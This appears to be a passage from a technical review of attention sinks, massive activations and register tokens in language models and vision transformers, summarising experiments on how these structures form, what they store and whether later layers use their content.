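Here r_k is the sum of the squared weights that the matrix puts on coordinate k, divided by the average of that sum over all coordinates. A coordinate with average weight scores 0.5, and one with zero weight scores 1. The same formula applied to an output matrix measures how weakly a layer can write to the coordinate.

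The researchers themselves trained three Llama-type models, with 135 million, 1.28 billion and 2.56 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model, each on only 5 billion tokens. Each model had between 5 and 10 massive coordinates. The researchers took each coordinate's highest score in any layer, then the median of those scores for each model. The table gives the range of these medians across the four models, converted back into r_k.

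| Matrix | Erasure score | Squared weight relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Attention values | 0.70–0.78 | 28–43% |
| Attention queries | 0.63–0.66 | 52–59% |
| MLP input | 0.59–0.66 | 52–69% |
| Attention keys | 0.53–0.59 | 69–89% |
| Attention output | 0.49–0.51 | 96–104% |
| MLP output | 0.49 | 104% |

In the value, query and MLP input matrices, nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate. The output matrices did not show this avoidance of the massive coordinates, and on ordinary text both attention and MLPs added more to them than to the rest.

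For keys, the difference was small, and statistically clear in only one of the four models. On a second measure, how much of a coordinate lies along the directions that a matrix reads least, the massive coordinates stood out in the key matrices too. The mechanism would predict a weaker result for keys, because a head identifies the sink by its key. That key comes almost entirely from the massive coordinates, so a key matrix that discarded them would destroy the sink.

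The team then retrained the 1.28-billion-parameter model in three ways, each of which kept one set of matrices sensitive to every coordinate. Two versions made the value matrices read all directions equally, either by freezing them at random values or by constraining their training. The third froze the MLP input matrices. Massive activations still appeared in all three. The largest fell from 2,270 to about 2,100 in the first two versions and to 681 in the third. Perplexity stayed close to the original 14.2 and improved slightly, to 13.7, when the MLP input matrices were frozen.

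The scores mostly show that the blindness stayed where it already was, although Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that it moves to other matrices when one route is closed. With the value matrices forced open, the queries scored 0.61 and 0.64, against 0.65 in the original model, and the MLP inputs scored 0.64, against 0.63. The clearest sign of a move was in the third version, where the score for keys rose from 0.55 to 0.63.

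Weak reading is probably only part of the explanation. A squared weight of 28% means a matrix responds to the coordinate about half as strongly as to an average one. At the first token, the normalized massive coordinates can be over a thousand times larger than the others, as in the example above, so they would still dominate what the layer receives. The last layers of Llama 2 also do erase the vector. Finally, the score treats each coordinate separately, but massive coordinates keep nearly fixed proportions to one another, so a value matrix could read each of them and still map their usual combination to almost nothing.

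Training seems to favour this arrangement. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, after 2,300 of 20,000 training steps, the MLPs already read the coordinates that would become massive more weakly than the others. The large gains that produce the massive activations distinguished those coordinates only after 4,500 steps. This order does not prove that one causes the other. At the end of training, one more simulated step would still have increased the massive activations in every layer, mainly because of the optimizer's momentum from earlier steps.

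A direction that the logit lens misses can carry information between layers only if a later layer reads it. The unembedding reads Llama 2's sink vector weakly. If the layers also read it weakly, apart from using it to place attention, then the largest hidden signal in the network is a poor candidate for hidden computation. However, the erasure scores cover only a handful of coordinates and don't measure the dark content of ordinary tokens, which Kuleshova and colleagues found that models need for copying and for following a passage.

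### What sinks are for

The most common account is that a sink switches a head off, since attending to a token with a small value adds little to the residual stream. Ran-Milo's theorem shows that softmax attention sometimes needs a sink to do this, and the heads in Gemma and Llama 2 do something similar. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, confirm that sink tokens have unusually small values in the models they trained. The gates in the table above also support this account. Sinks become almost unnecessary when a gate can shut off a head's output depending on the input, but they remain when the gate is fixed.

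A related account is that sinks limit over-mixing across the whole network. If every layer mixes information between tokens, the states of a long text may blur together. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes work by Barbero and colleagues in which a small change to one token spread less through the network when a sink was present. They also found sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. If blurring in long texts were the main problem, though, one would expect training on long contexts to strengthen sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter models, raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the sink ratio, while dropping the early positions from the loss reduced it sharply. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* concludes that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby tokens when distant ones are not useful.

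Other researchers see the constant vector as an implicit bias, a fixed term that the model learns because the architecture doesn't provide one. MIT HAN Lab reports that giving attention an explicit learned key and value reduced massive activations, as this account predicts. The account explains why the vector is constant better than it explains when heads use it, because their use of it depends on the query, and therefore on the text.

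Chen and colleagues start from training instead. During training, an algorithm works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient for each internal vector, which indicates how a small change to that vector would alter the loss. If a_ts is the attention that token t pays to token s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t, then the gradient for the value of s is

a_ss g_s + a_(s+1)s g_(s+1) + … + a_Ts g_T

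where T is the last token. A sink has large weights in every term, so it collects gradients from the whole text. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in the team's own smaller ones, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. A large state counteracts this, because the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm shrinks in proportion as the state grows. Massive activations could therefore protect the earlier layers from the pressure that sinks create.

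To test the idea, the researchers trained models with V-scale, which replaces each value v by

|v|² / (|v|² + C) · v

where C is a learned constant. Small values, such as those of sinks, then pass back much less gradient. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical gradient ratio at the first token fell from 40 to 5.6. The sinks remained, while the massive activations shrank considerably. A control version changed only the gradients and left the values themselves untouched, and it had much the same effect.

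That control makes this the best-supported explanation of why activations become massive, at least in small Llama-type models. It is compatible with the idea that sinks switch heads off, because it explains how training changes the model in response to sinks, not why sinks form.

### Models with fewer sinks

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a model with a proper off switch should not need them. Gated attention provides one. It multiplies each number in a head's output y by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the state x of the current token:

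gated output = sigmoid(W_g x) ⊙ y

where W_g is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, report that this design, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The production model Qwen3-Next now uses it. In their own analysis of a gated model with about a billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the gate weakened patterns aligned with the sink more than other patterns. Most of that difference disappeared when they replaced each head's separate gate values with their average.

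The gate has to act on individual heads. A single gate per token left a sink ratio of 31% in the 7-billion-parameter experiments, against 6% with one gate per head, although both nearly eliminated massive activations.

OpenAI took another route with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Each head has a learned number b that enters only the denominator of the softmax:

weight_j = exp(score_j) / (exp(b) + exp(score_1) + … + exp(score_n))

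When every score is far below b, the weights sum to almost zero, so the head can output almost nothing without a sink token. Xiao and colleagues had fixed b at zero in 160-million-parameter models, but this version still worked best when the cache kept several first tokens. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text did better, since the cache needed to keep only that token. However, the model depended on the token so heavily that removing it raised perplexity from 18 to 1,235, whereas an ordinary model without its first tokens reached only 28.

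Removing sinks does not seem to hurt performance much. The gated 7-billion-parameter model predicted text as well as the ungated one. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 without the gate. In Rizwan and colleagues' own experiments, on models with only about a million parameters, gating did not reproduce the published effect on sinks. Given the clear results at 7 billion parameters, this failure probably has more to do with the models' small size than with gating.

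Weakening massive activations while keeping the sinks can also help. With V-scale, a billion-parameter model found the right item among several similar ones in 62% of 8,192-token texts, compared with 48% for the standard model. Results on other retrieval tests were mixed. The V-scale model also worked better in low-precision arithmetic, where one enormous number can use up the available range. When Shi and colleagues partly masked the dominant coordinates in Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning, its scores on several benchmarks each rose by less than one percentage point, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on a broad test of knowledge.

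It would also be useful to repeat the dark subspace experiments on gated models, because they have hardly any sink to disturb. If Cancedda's explanation accounts for most of the dark content's importance, deleting that content should do much less damage in these models. Any large effect that remained would have to come from tokens other than the sink.

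## Can an attention sink carry information about the input?

The first token is a reliable sink because its state is nearly constant, but for the same reason it can store almost nothing about a prompt. In a model that processes text from left to right, a start marker cannot receive information from later tokens, so a program could compute its keys and values before receiving the prompt.

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by letting the start marker attend to the whole prompt at one layer during prompt processing. In four models that take both images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over step-by-step prompting alone. Later layers can therefore function when the first token contains prompt content, which never happens in an unmodified model. Whether they use this content is less clear, because the change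 also weakened the sink and shifted attention to the prompt itself, which could explain the gain.

The argument fails in three situations. In models without a start marker, such as Qwen3, the first token's state could depend on which word opened the text, though little of that difference survives normalization. The opening word also has little effect on the sink in GPT-2. When *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) zeroed the start token's embedding and kept its position signal, the first position still drew 99.7% of its usual attention. The argument also fails for sinks at later positions, and for models such as BERT and most vision transformers, where attention is bidirectional, so every token can use the whole input.

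Even a constant sink can have an effect that depends on the input, because the attention it receives varies. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 8 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0, so the sink gets 97% of the attention. If one of those tokens matches what the head responds to and scores 10 instead, the sink's share falls to 12%. The amount of the sink's value that the head copies therefore indicates whether a token matched. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the first token's values, though small, tend to point away from those of content tokens, so copying more of the sink may also cancel some content.

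These amounts vary enough for a classifier to use. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that detects false answers from the attention that the strongest sinks receive in each head. But this information ends up in the token that attends to the sink, not in the sink itself. The classifier also relied mostly on sinks with large values. Start markers usually lack these, so much of the classifier's signal may come from later tokens.

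### Later tokens that draw attention

A sink further into the text could in principle store a summary of everything before it. Some models have such sinks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that on ordinary prose, Llama 2 7B and OLMo use both the start marker and the first delimiter as sinks, while Llama 3.1 8B uses only the start marker.

Cancedda examined later tokens in Llama 2 13B that receive heavy attention. From layer 4 onwards, a token counted as heavily attended if it received on average more than 1.8% of the attention of the tokens after it, with little variation between those tokens. About 3% of all combinations of token and layer qualified. Cancedda then divided the length of the dark part of the state by the length of the rest. The average ratio across all tokens stayed below 0.75 at every layer, but for the heavily attended tokens it rose considerably from about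 layer 13.

These tokens had a cosine similarity to the first token of close to zero, much like any other token. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cancedda had expected the tokens to resemble the first token, which would have made them additional sinks of the same kind. Cancedda concluded that the results neither confirm nor rule out that they are sinks, and that they seem to occupy a different part of the dark subspace.

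That part is large. The dark subspace of this model has 256 dimensions, and two random directions in it would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in magnitude. The tokens therefore have plenty of room for content of their own, but the measurement gives the amount of dark content, not whether it changes with the text. That content may just be what attracts the attention.

### Catch, tag and release

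*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that later sinks tag groups of tokens. A run of tokens attends to the same sink (the catch), and a head copies the sink's value into each of them (the tag). The tokens carry this shared vector forward in the residual stream (the release), and a head in a deeper layer can use it to identify them as a group.

Their theorem shows how this could work in a model with two attention layers. The input is a list of numbers containing a separator, and the model must return the average of the numbers after the separator. Each token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. A number x starts as (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −s), where s is large.

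In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, so two numbers x and y score xy + 1, and a number and the separator score s. When s is large enough, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to it. The layer copies only the tag coordinate and reverses its sign, so each of these numbers receives about +s. In the simplest version of the second layer, the score between two tokens is the product of their tags, and the layer copies only the number coordinate.

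Take the list 3, 1, separator, 2, 4, with s = 30:

| | 3 | 1 | Separator | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −30) | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |
| After the first layer | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 29) | (4, 29) |
| Attention from the last token in the second layer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The numbers 3 and 1 come before the separator and cannot attend to it, so they receive only +1, which brings their tags to zero. The separator attends to itself, and the +30 it receives cancels its own −30. In the second layer, the last token scores 29 × 29 = 841 with each tagged number and 0 with everything else, so it splits its attention almost evenly between 2 and 4. The output is 3, whereas the average of all four numbers is 2.5.

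Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives one set of weights that solves the averaging task as s grows without limit. It does not exclude other solutions, so it does not establish their conclusion that averaging requires this mechanism. For its own task, Ran-Milo's theorem does exclude solutions without a sink. The revised version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, *Attention Sinks*, claims only that the mechanism can solve such a problem and emerges when a model trains on it.

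In the example, the separator's value is (0, 30) for every list, so it carries no information about the numbers. The input affects only which tokens receive the tag.

### Evidence from Phi-3 Medium

Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a real model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, by giving it a prompt and examining one head in layer 3. The head had two sinks, and its outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to. The states entering the MLP in layer 17 showed a similar grouping.

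The clusters in layer 3 are almost guaranteed, since a token that gives most of its attention to one sink receives roughly that sink's value. The grouping in layer 17 is more interesting because it suggests that the tag is still present there. However, tokens that share a sink may also be close together in the text, so they could cluster because they share a topic or have similar positions. Deleting the tag after layer 3 would show whether the later grouping depends on it.

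The researchers instead intervened by pruning, which compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. They compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three methods. Wanda and SparseGPT only remove weights, while OATS also keeps a low-rank part, a matrix that acts along a few directions. The attention matrices in the theorem are also low-rank. OATS preserved a sink in layer 36 that the other two methods lost. When they removed the low-rank part from layer 2, the sinks disappeared in the head they examined there.

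They then tested the compressed models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The three models performed similarly without worked examples in the prompt. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model began to outperform the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve.

This fits the idea that models use tags to keep examples apart. But the low-rank part affects much more than sinks, and a compression method could also preserve the ability to learn from examples by preserving attention better in general. The comparison would be more convincing if restoring only the lost sinks had repaired the SparseGPT model.

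The revised paper adds evidence that tags can carry information about the input. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal states, could predict from the tags whether a statement was true. A full stop comes after the whole statement, so a sink there could hold this information and pass it on. The probe results do not show that later layers use it.

### Secondary sinks

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, describe sinks that form only in the middle of the network. They ran long solutions to math problems through models from 11 families. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning, certain tokens looked ordinary until layer 22. That layer's MLP then gave them a very long vector in nearly the same direction as the first token's state, and they became sinks.

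These secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers. Longer vectors produced sinks that were stronger and lasted for more layers. The sinks appeared in most of the larger Qwen models but not in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen3-14B most were line breaks, spaces or digits. They formed where the first token's sink was weakest, so they may compensate for that weakness.

These sinks are poor places to store content because a vector like the first token's dominates their states, and normalization then leaves little of what the token held before. Some content could survive, since Wong and colleagues counted any token whose cosine similarity to the first token was above 0.95, and up to 31% of such a state's length can lie in other directions. The tokens that Cancedda studied must be something else, because they were almost perpendicular to the first token.

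Which tokens become secondary sinks depends on the text. Wong and colleagues often prevented sinks from forming by replacing the early states of future sinks with an average ordinary state, and replacements at later layers worked more often. The layers before the 22nd therefore gradually determine where the sinks will be. The experiment did not test whether later tokens receive any information from the sinks, and the researchers leave open what effect the sinks have on the model's output.

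Training on mathematics seems to produce many more secondary sinks. On the same 30 solutions, Qwen2-7B had 7 and Qwen2-Math-7B had 68,709. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks support reasoning, but the counts alone are weak evidence for this, especially as the two models also use different settings for encoding position.

### Swapping a sink's content

If a sink stores something about a particular input, replacing its value with a sink's value from another input should disrupt the model. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tried this in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They distinguished null sinks, which have very small values and let a head do nothing, from broadcast sinks, which have values of ordinary size and add almost the same vector to every patch.

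Zeroing the value of a null sink hardly changed the final states of the patches. Zeroing the value of a broadcast sink changed them substantially, so its content matters. But replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with that of an ordinary token. Most of what these sinks broadcast therefore seems not to depend on the image, even though they could have drawn on all of it.

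The transformer architecture allows an attention sink to carry information about the input. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add a transformed copy of one token to all the others, and it learned a sink that carried that token's content. Broadcasting can remain useful even when a model has another way to turn off a head's output. When they trained an image model with gated attention, which provides this, null sinks disappeared, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

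There seems to be no equivalent test for later sinks in language models. Cancedda's swap and the shuffling by Kuleshova and colleagues changed the dark content of every token except the first, so neither isolates the sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) offers indirect evidence from models that combine a language model with image input. In one of these models, most layers can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, which excludes the usual text sink. In those layers, a few image tokens took 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. In the layers that could reach the text sink, no image token took a large share. The few image tokens therefore appear to substitute for the text sink, a role that requires no information about the image.

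### How much a tag could convey

If a text has eight sinks and each token carries the tag of one of them, the tag shows which of eight segments the token belongs to, which is 3 bits per token. Neighbouring tokens mostly share a tag, so the total for the text is much smaller than 3 bits times the number of tokens. Specifying the seven boundaries between segments in a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 57 bits, and punctuation already marks many of those boundaries.

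Written reasoning can convey far more information than researchers have so far read from the tags that sinks produce. Llama 2 13B's average loss of 2.47 on web text corresponds to about 3.6 bits per token, so 200 tokens of similar text contain about 710 bits. A sink's value is a vector with many coordinates and could in principle hold as much, but the content read from tags, such as whether a statement is true, is about one bit per statement. Each step of reasoning must also build on the result of the previous one. A segment label could help a model track which example or claim a token belongs to, but it would not contain the steps.

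## What do registers in vision transformers store?

Large vision transformers seem to set aside a few tokens for internal use. Researchers can read a lot about an image from these tokens, but most tests that replace the tokens' content suggest that the models hardly depend on that content.

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and uses a linear map to turn the pixels of each patch into a vector. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches gives 256 patch tokens. The model adds a position signal to each patch token and puts a summary token in front, which starts as the same learned vector for every image. Every token can attend to all the others, so the summary token, unlike a language model's start marker, can gather information from the whole image in a single layer. Classifiers usually read the final state of the summary token, while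 programs that outline objects or estimate depth read the patch tokens.

Most vision transformers have no vocabulary or unembedding, so the logit lens does not apply to them and they have no exact counterpart to the dark subspace. To learn what such a model has computed, people instead look at patch features, which they take to describe each part of the image, or at attention maps, which show how much the summary token attends to each patch. These two methods resemble the logit lens only in that they also miss some of what the model computes.

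### Long vectors on empty background

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) started from a problem with DINOv2, a Meta model trained on images without labels. DINOv2 did well on most tasks, but it gave poor results when used with an object-locating program that had worked well with the earlier DINO model. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the picture, and the tokens there had vectors about ten times as long as normal. In the largest version, most patch tokens had vectors shorter than 100, while 2.37% had vectors longer than 150.

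These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to lie on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, so the model could discard what those patches showed without losing much information.

Linear probes indicated that outlier tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches. A probe identified an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. Outliers were also less useful for reconstructing their patch's pixels, but they were more useful for classifying the whole image. A classifier trained on one randomly chosen token per image identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy from outliers and 17.1% from ordinary tokens, compared with 87.3% from the summary token. The gap between outliers and ordinary tokens was wider for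 car models, at 85.2% against 10.8%, but much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at 69.0% against 65.8%.

A patch of plain background does not show which aircraft is in the picture, so its token must have obtained that information from other patches through attention. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim about storage but do not test retrieval, because a token that attends widely would summarize the image even if no later layer used the summary.

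### Adding registers

If the model needs spare tokens, we can add some that do not represent any part of the image. Darcet and colleagues added a few such tokens, which they called registers, with learned starting vectors. They trained the models from scratch and discarded the registers at the output. In these models, the unusually long vectors appeared in the registers and no longer in any patch token.

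One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, and using four increased computation by less than 2%. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the object-locating program succeeded on 55.4% of images in one test, up from 35.3%. On the same test, the success rate fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

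The register also took over the outliers' content. In a model with a single register, a probe on that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for outliers in the same kind of model without one. The model discards its registers at the end, so they resemble a null space made of whole tokens instead of directions. Their content can affect the output only if other tokens copy some of it through attention in an earlier layer.

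### Replacing the content with a constant

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* directly tests whether that happens. In DINOv2 models with four registers, the researchers replaced every register's state after every layer with its average over 10,000 training images. These averages contain no information about the current image, yet ImageNet accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest.

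*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result by finding what creates the outliers. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, they appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons have consistently large activations at outlier positions. To find such "register neurons" automatically, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation at the outlier positions over many images and kept the ten highest from layers up to the fifth. To move an outlier, they took each of these neurons' largest activation anywhere in the image, wrote it in at a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier appeared at the new position, and with several positions they could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Random neurons had no such effect, even when given the register neurons' large values. A large DINOv2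 model had fewer than 25 register neurons in the layer where its outliers form.

Turning a patch into an outlier erases the information about what it shows. Jiang and colleagues used photographs of objects with a misleading word written on top. The word fooled a CLIP model 50.5% of the time. After they moved the outliers onto the word, it fooled the model 7.5% of the time, about as often as when they painted over the word in the image.

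Outliers can also be moved out of the image and into a blank token appended to the input. This "test-time register" gave an existing model most of the benefits of trained registers. In the large DINOv2 model, it raised the score for locating objects from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for trained registers. A probe on the token classified ImageNet pictures with 84.5% accuracy, although the token had started as a vector of zeros.

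The most informative comparison used the base OpenCLIP model, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors for the category names:

| Version of the model | ImageNet accuracy | Has a sink | Sink can hold image content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Outliers moved to a test-time register | 71.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Register neurons set to zero | 55.6% | No | No |
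| Register neurons set to zero, constant key and value added | 71.3% | Yes | No |

Switching off the register neurons lowered the model's accuracy by 15.7 points, or about a fifth of its correct answers. In the last row, each attention head also received one extra key and value, which were the test-time register's key and value averaged over 1,000 images. These averages contain no information specific to the current image, but adding them restored the full accuracy. The loss therefore came from the missing attention sink rather than from losing the information in the outliers. Language models break down in a similar way when the first tokens drop out of their cache.

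Both experiments measured classification, which depends on a summary token that also gathers global information. If the registers only duplicate that information, replacing them would not noticeably harm classification, even if the model sometimes uses them. Other tasks could also need image properties that do not help identify an object. Fesser and colleagues, who examined patch states rather than a classifier in their swaps, likewise found that most of what a sink broadcasts does not depend on the image, though some of it may.

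### Appearance and structure

Lighting and colour are good candidates for such properties. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to rebuild pictures from the final tokens of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The rebuilt pictures were more faithful when the decoders received the four registers as well as all the patches. Adding the registers to a linear probe on all the patches also raised the share of variance it explained in an image's average colour from 57% to 66%. When they kept an image's patches but took the registers from a recoloured copy, the average colour of the rebuilt picture moved about halfway towards the copy's. From the registers alone, a decoder recovered some colour and texture but little of the objects.

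The registers thus hold information about appearance in a form that is easy to use. But the decoder is a separate network trained to use this information, so the result does not show that any layer of the vision transformer uses it.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reports that intervening inside the model had a much larger effect than the constant-replacement tests would suggest. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a state as a small number of active features, on layer 8 of the small DINOv2. Removing the five most active features from the registers reduced the similarity between the edited and original patch representations by 48%, while doing the same to outliers reduced it by 0.3%. Removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47%, so the choice of features hardly mattered.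 Varma and colleagues conclude that registers stabilize the network whatever the image. Part of the reduction may come from the autoencoder, since its reconstructions of register states had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals.

They also replaced registers with averages. One replacement changed almost nothing, but a second caused an abrupt drop in similarity. This drop is hard to reconcile with the small model's 81.7% accuracy when all four registers were replaced with constants at every layer, unless the patch representations changed in ways that do not matter for classification. Another weakness of the comparison with outliers is that Darcet and colleagues found none in the small DINOv2, so the "outliers" here were just the longest 2.37% of its patch vectors.

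### Outliers in other architectures

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the original probes and extended them to more models. The table gives the accuracy of probes on one token per image. For each model, the outliers are the longest 2% of vectors, whether or not these stood clearly apart from the rest.

| Model | Image class: summary | Image class: ordinary | Image class: outlier | Position: ordinary | Position: outlier |
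|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| DINOv2, small | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| DeiT3, medium | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Swin, small | 82.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| PVT, b2 | 80.9% | 69.3% | 63.5% | 37.8% | 100% |

Outliers classify the image better than ordinary patches do in the giant DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT3. OpenCLIP and DeiT3 have fewer than 300 million parameters, so outliers are not confined to very large networks. The small DINOv2 has no real outliers, so it serves as a control, and it shows hardly any difference in classification.

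The loss of local information is less general. In OpenCLIP and DeiT3, even ordinary tokens carry little information about their position, so outliers can't lose much of it. But in both models, pixels are reconstructed much less accurately from outliers than from ordinary tokens. The last two models merge or shrink their grids of tokens from stage to stage and have no summary token, so the researchers averaged the final patches instead. In PVT, the long vectors identify their position perfectly but classify the image worse than other tokens do, the reverse of what Darcet and colleagues found. A long vector therefore doesn't prove that a token stores a global summary.

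A bright spot in an attention map does not always mark a long vector, either. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in the large DINOv2's attention maps at tokens whose vector lengths looked normal. Checking only attention or only vector length would therefore miss some of the unusual tokens.

They also tested whether registers add useful information to the usual inputs of a DINOv2 classifier, the summary token and the average of the patches. Including registers in the input changed the base model's accuracy from 85.1% to 84.9%, and accuracy changed just as little for the other model sizes. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) had reported that registers hold valuable information beyond the summary token. Both findings can be right, since colour and lighting may help with some tasks but not with telling ImageNet categories apart.

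### Template tokens in image generators

Image generators offer better evidence of a sink whose content the model uses. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies Qwen-Image, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Text tokens and image tokens attend to each other in every layer. The text tokens come from a language model that wraps the prompt in a fixed chat format, so five template tokens, such as the marker that closes the user's turn, follow the prompt.

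For the prompt "An apple", image tokens gave 23% of their attention to the template tokens and 2% to the prompt. But the template tokens contain very little information about the prompt when they enter the generator. Li and colleagues averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and substituted the average for the template tokens of 40 other prompts. The new images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals.

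The template tokens seem to get their content inside the generator. In a one-step version of the model, the researchers blocked the template tokens from attending to the prompt, and the apple still appeared in the picture. When they blocked attention to the image tokens instead, the apple disappeared once the block covered the first two layers. They infer that the first layer passes the meaning of the prompt to the image tokens, and that the second passes it to the template tokens, where later layers can read it.

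In another experiment, they copied the queries, keys and values of selected heads from a run that drew a banana into the run that drew the apple. Copying the 18% or so of the model's 1,440 heads that attended least to the prompt was enough to produce a banana, while copying the heads that attended most to it was not.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the template tokens' content. The copied heads also included keys and values from the banana run's image tokens, which could have carried the information about the banana on their own. Blocking attention changes the state of the sink as well as its content, and the OpenCLIP results show that a faulty sink can do a lot of damage by itself. Replacing the template tokens' states in the middle layers with an average over many prompts, as in the OpenCLIP test, would separate the effect of losing the content from the effect of disrupting the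 sink.

Li and colleagues' pruning results also leave room for doubt. The researchers switched off different sets of 288 heads for the last 80% of the steps and tested whether the pictures matched their prompts. The unedited model scored 76.1. The score fell to 75.5 without the heads that attended most to the prompt, to 69.6 without those that attended most to the template, and to 51.3 without randomly chosen heads. So, at least after the early steps that settle which object to draw, heads that read the template tokens matter more than those that read the prompt, but much less than typical heads.

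A model can learn to use registers for communication when it is designed to do so. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) adds registers to each image in a sequence and uses them to gather information and exchange it between the images.

### Do language models read the outliers?

Many systems that answer questions about pictures pass the patch tokens of a vision transformer to a language model. Researchers disagree about whether the language model uses the outliers among these tokens, even for a single system, LLaVA-1.5 7B.

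*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found about three to five outlier tokens per image, each of which received roughly seven times as much attention from the language model as an ordinary image token. The system did well on broad questions about simple pictures when given only the outliers, but it did better on questions about details when the outliers were left out.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model largely ignores the outliers. Removing them changed the average score over a range of benchmarks from 52.7 to 52.8. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in a related system based on Llama 3. They moved the outliers to a test-time register that they did not pass to the language model, and the average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

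The performance results are compatible. The outliers hold enough information for the language model to answer some questions, but the other tokens hold the same information, so performance doesn't drop without the outliers. The disagreement over attention is harder to explain, though the two teams used different length cutoffs to define an outlier.

The outliers could contain information specific to an image. Fan and colleagues also argue that they don't, because the outliers' averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. But at a similarity of 0.99, up to 14% of a vector's length can differ between images, and a few huge coordinates shared by all outliers would raise the similarity whatever the other coordinates contained.

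These combined systems do have a vocabulary, so we can see what a reading in words would miss. Fan and colleagues compared image tokens with the language model's input embeddings. In early and middle layers, this revealed the names of objects more often than the logit lens did. For the group of outliers as a whole, the closest match was the fragment "igh". Luo and colleagues instead ran image tokens through all the layers of the language model, blocked the tokens from exchanging information, and read the resulting predictions. For 300 pictures of cats, the outliers were strongly associated with "cat". The comparison is not entirely fair, because averaging over a group removes most of what is specific to one picture. Still, it shows that a meaningless match with the input embeddings does not rule out content that later layers can extract.

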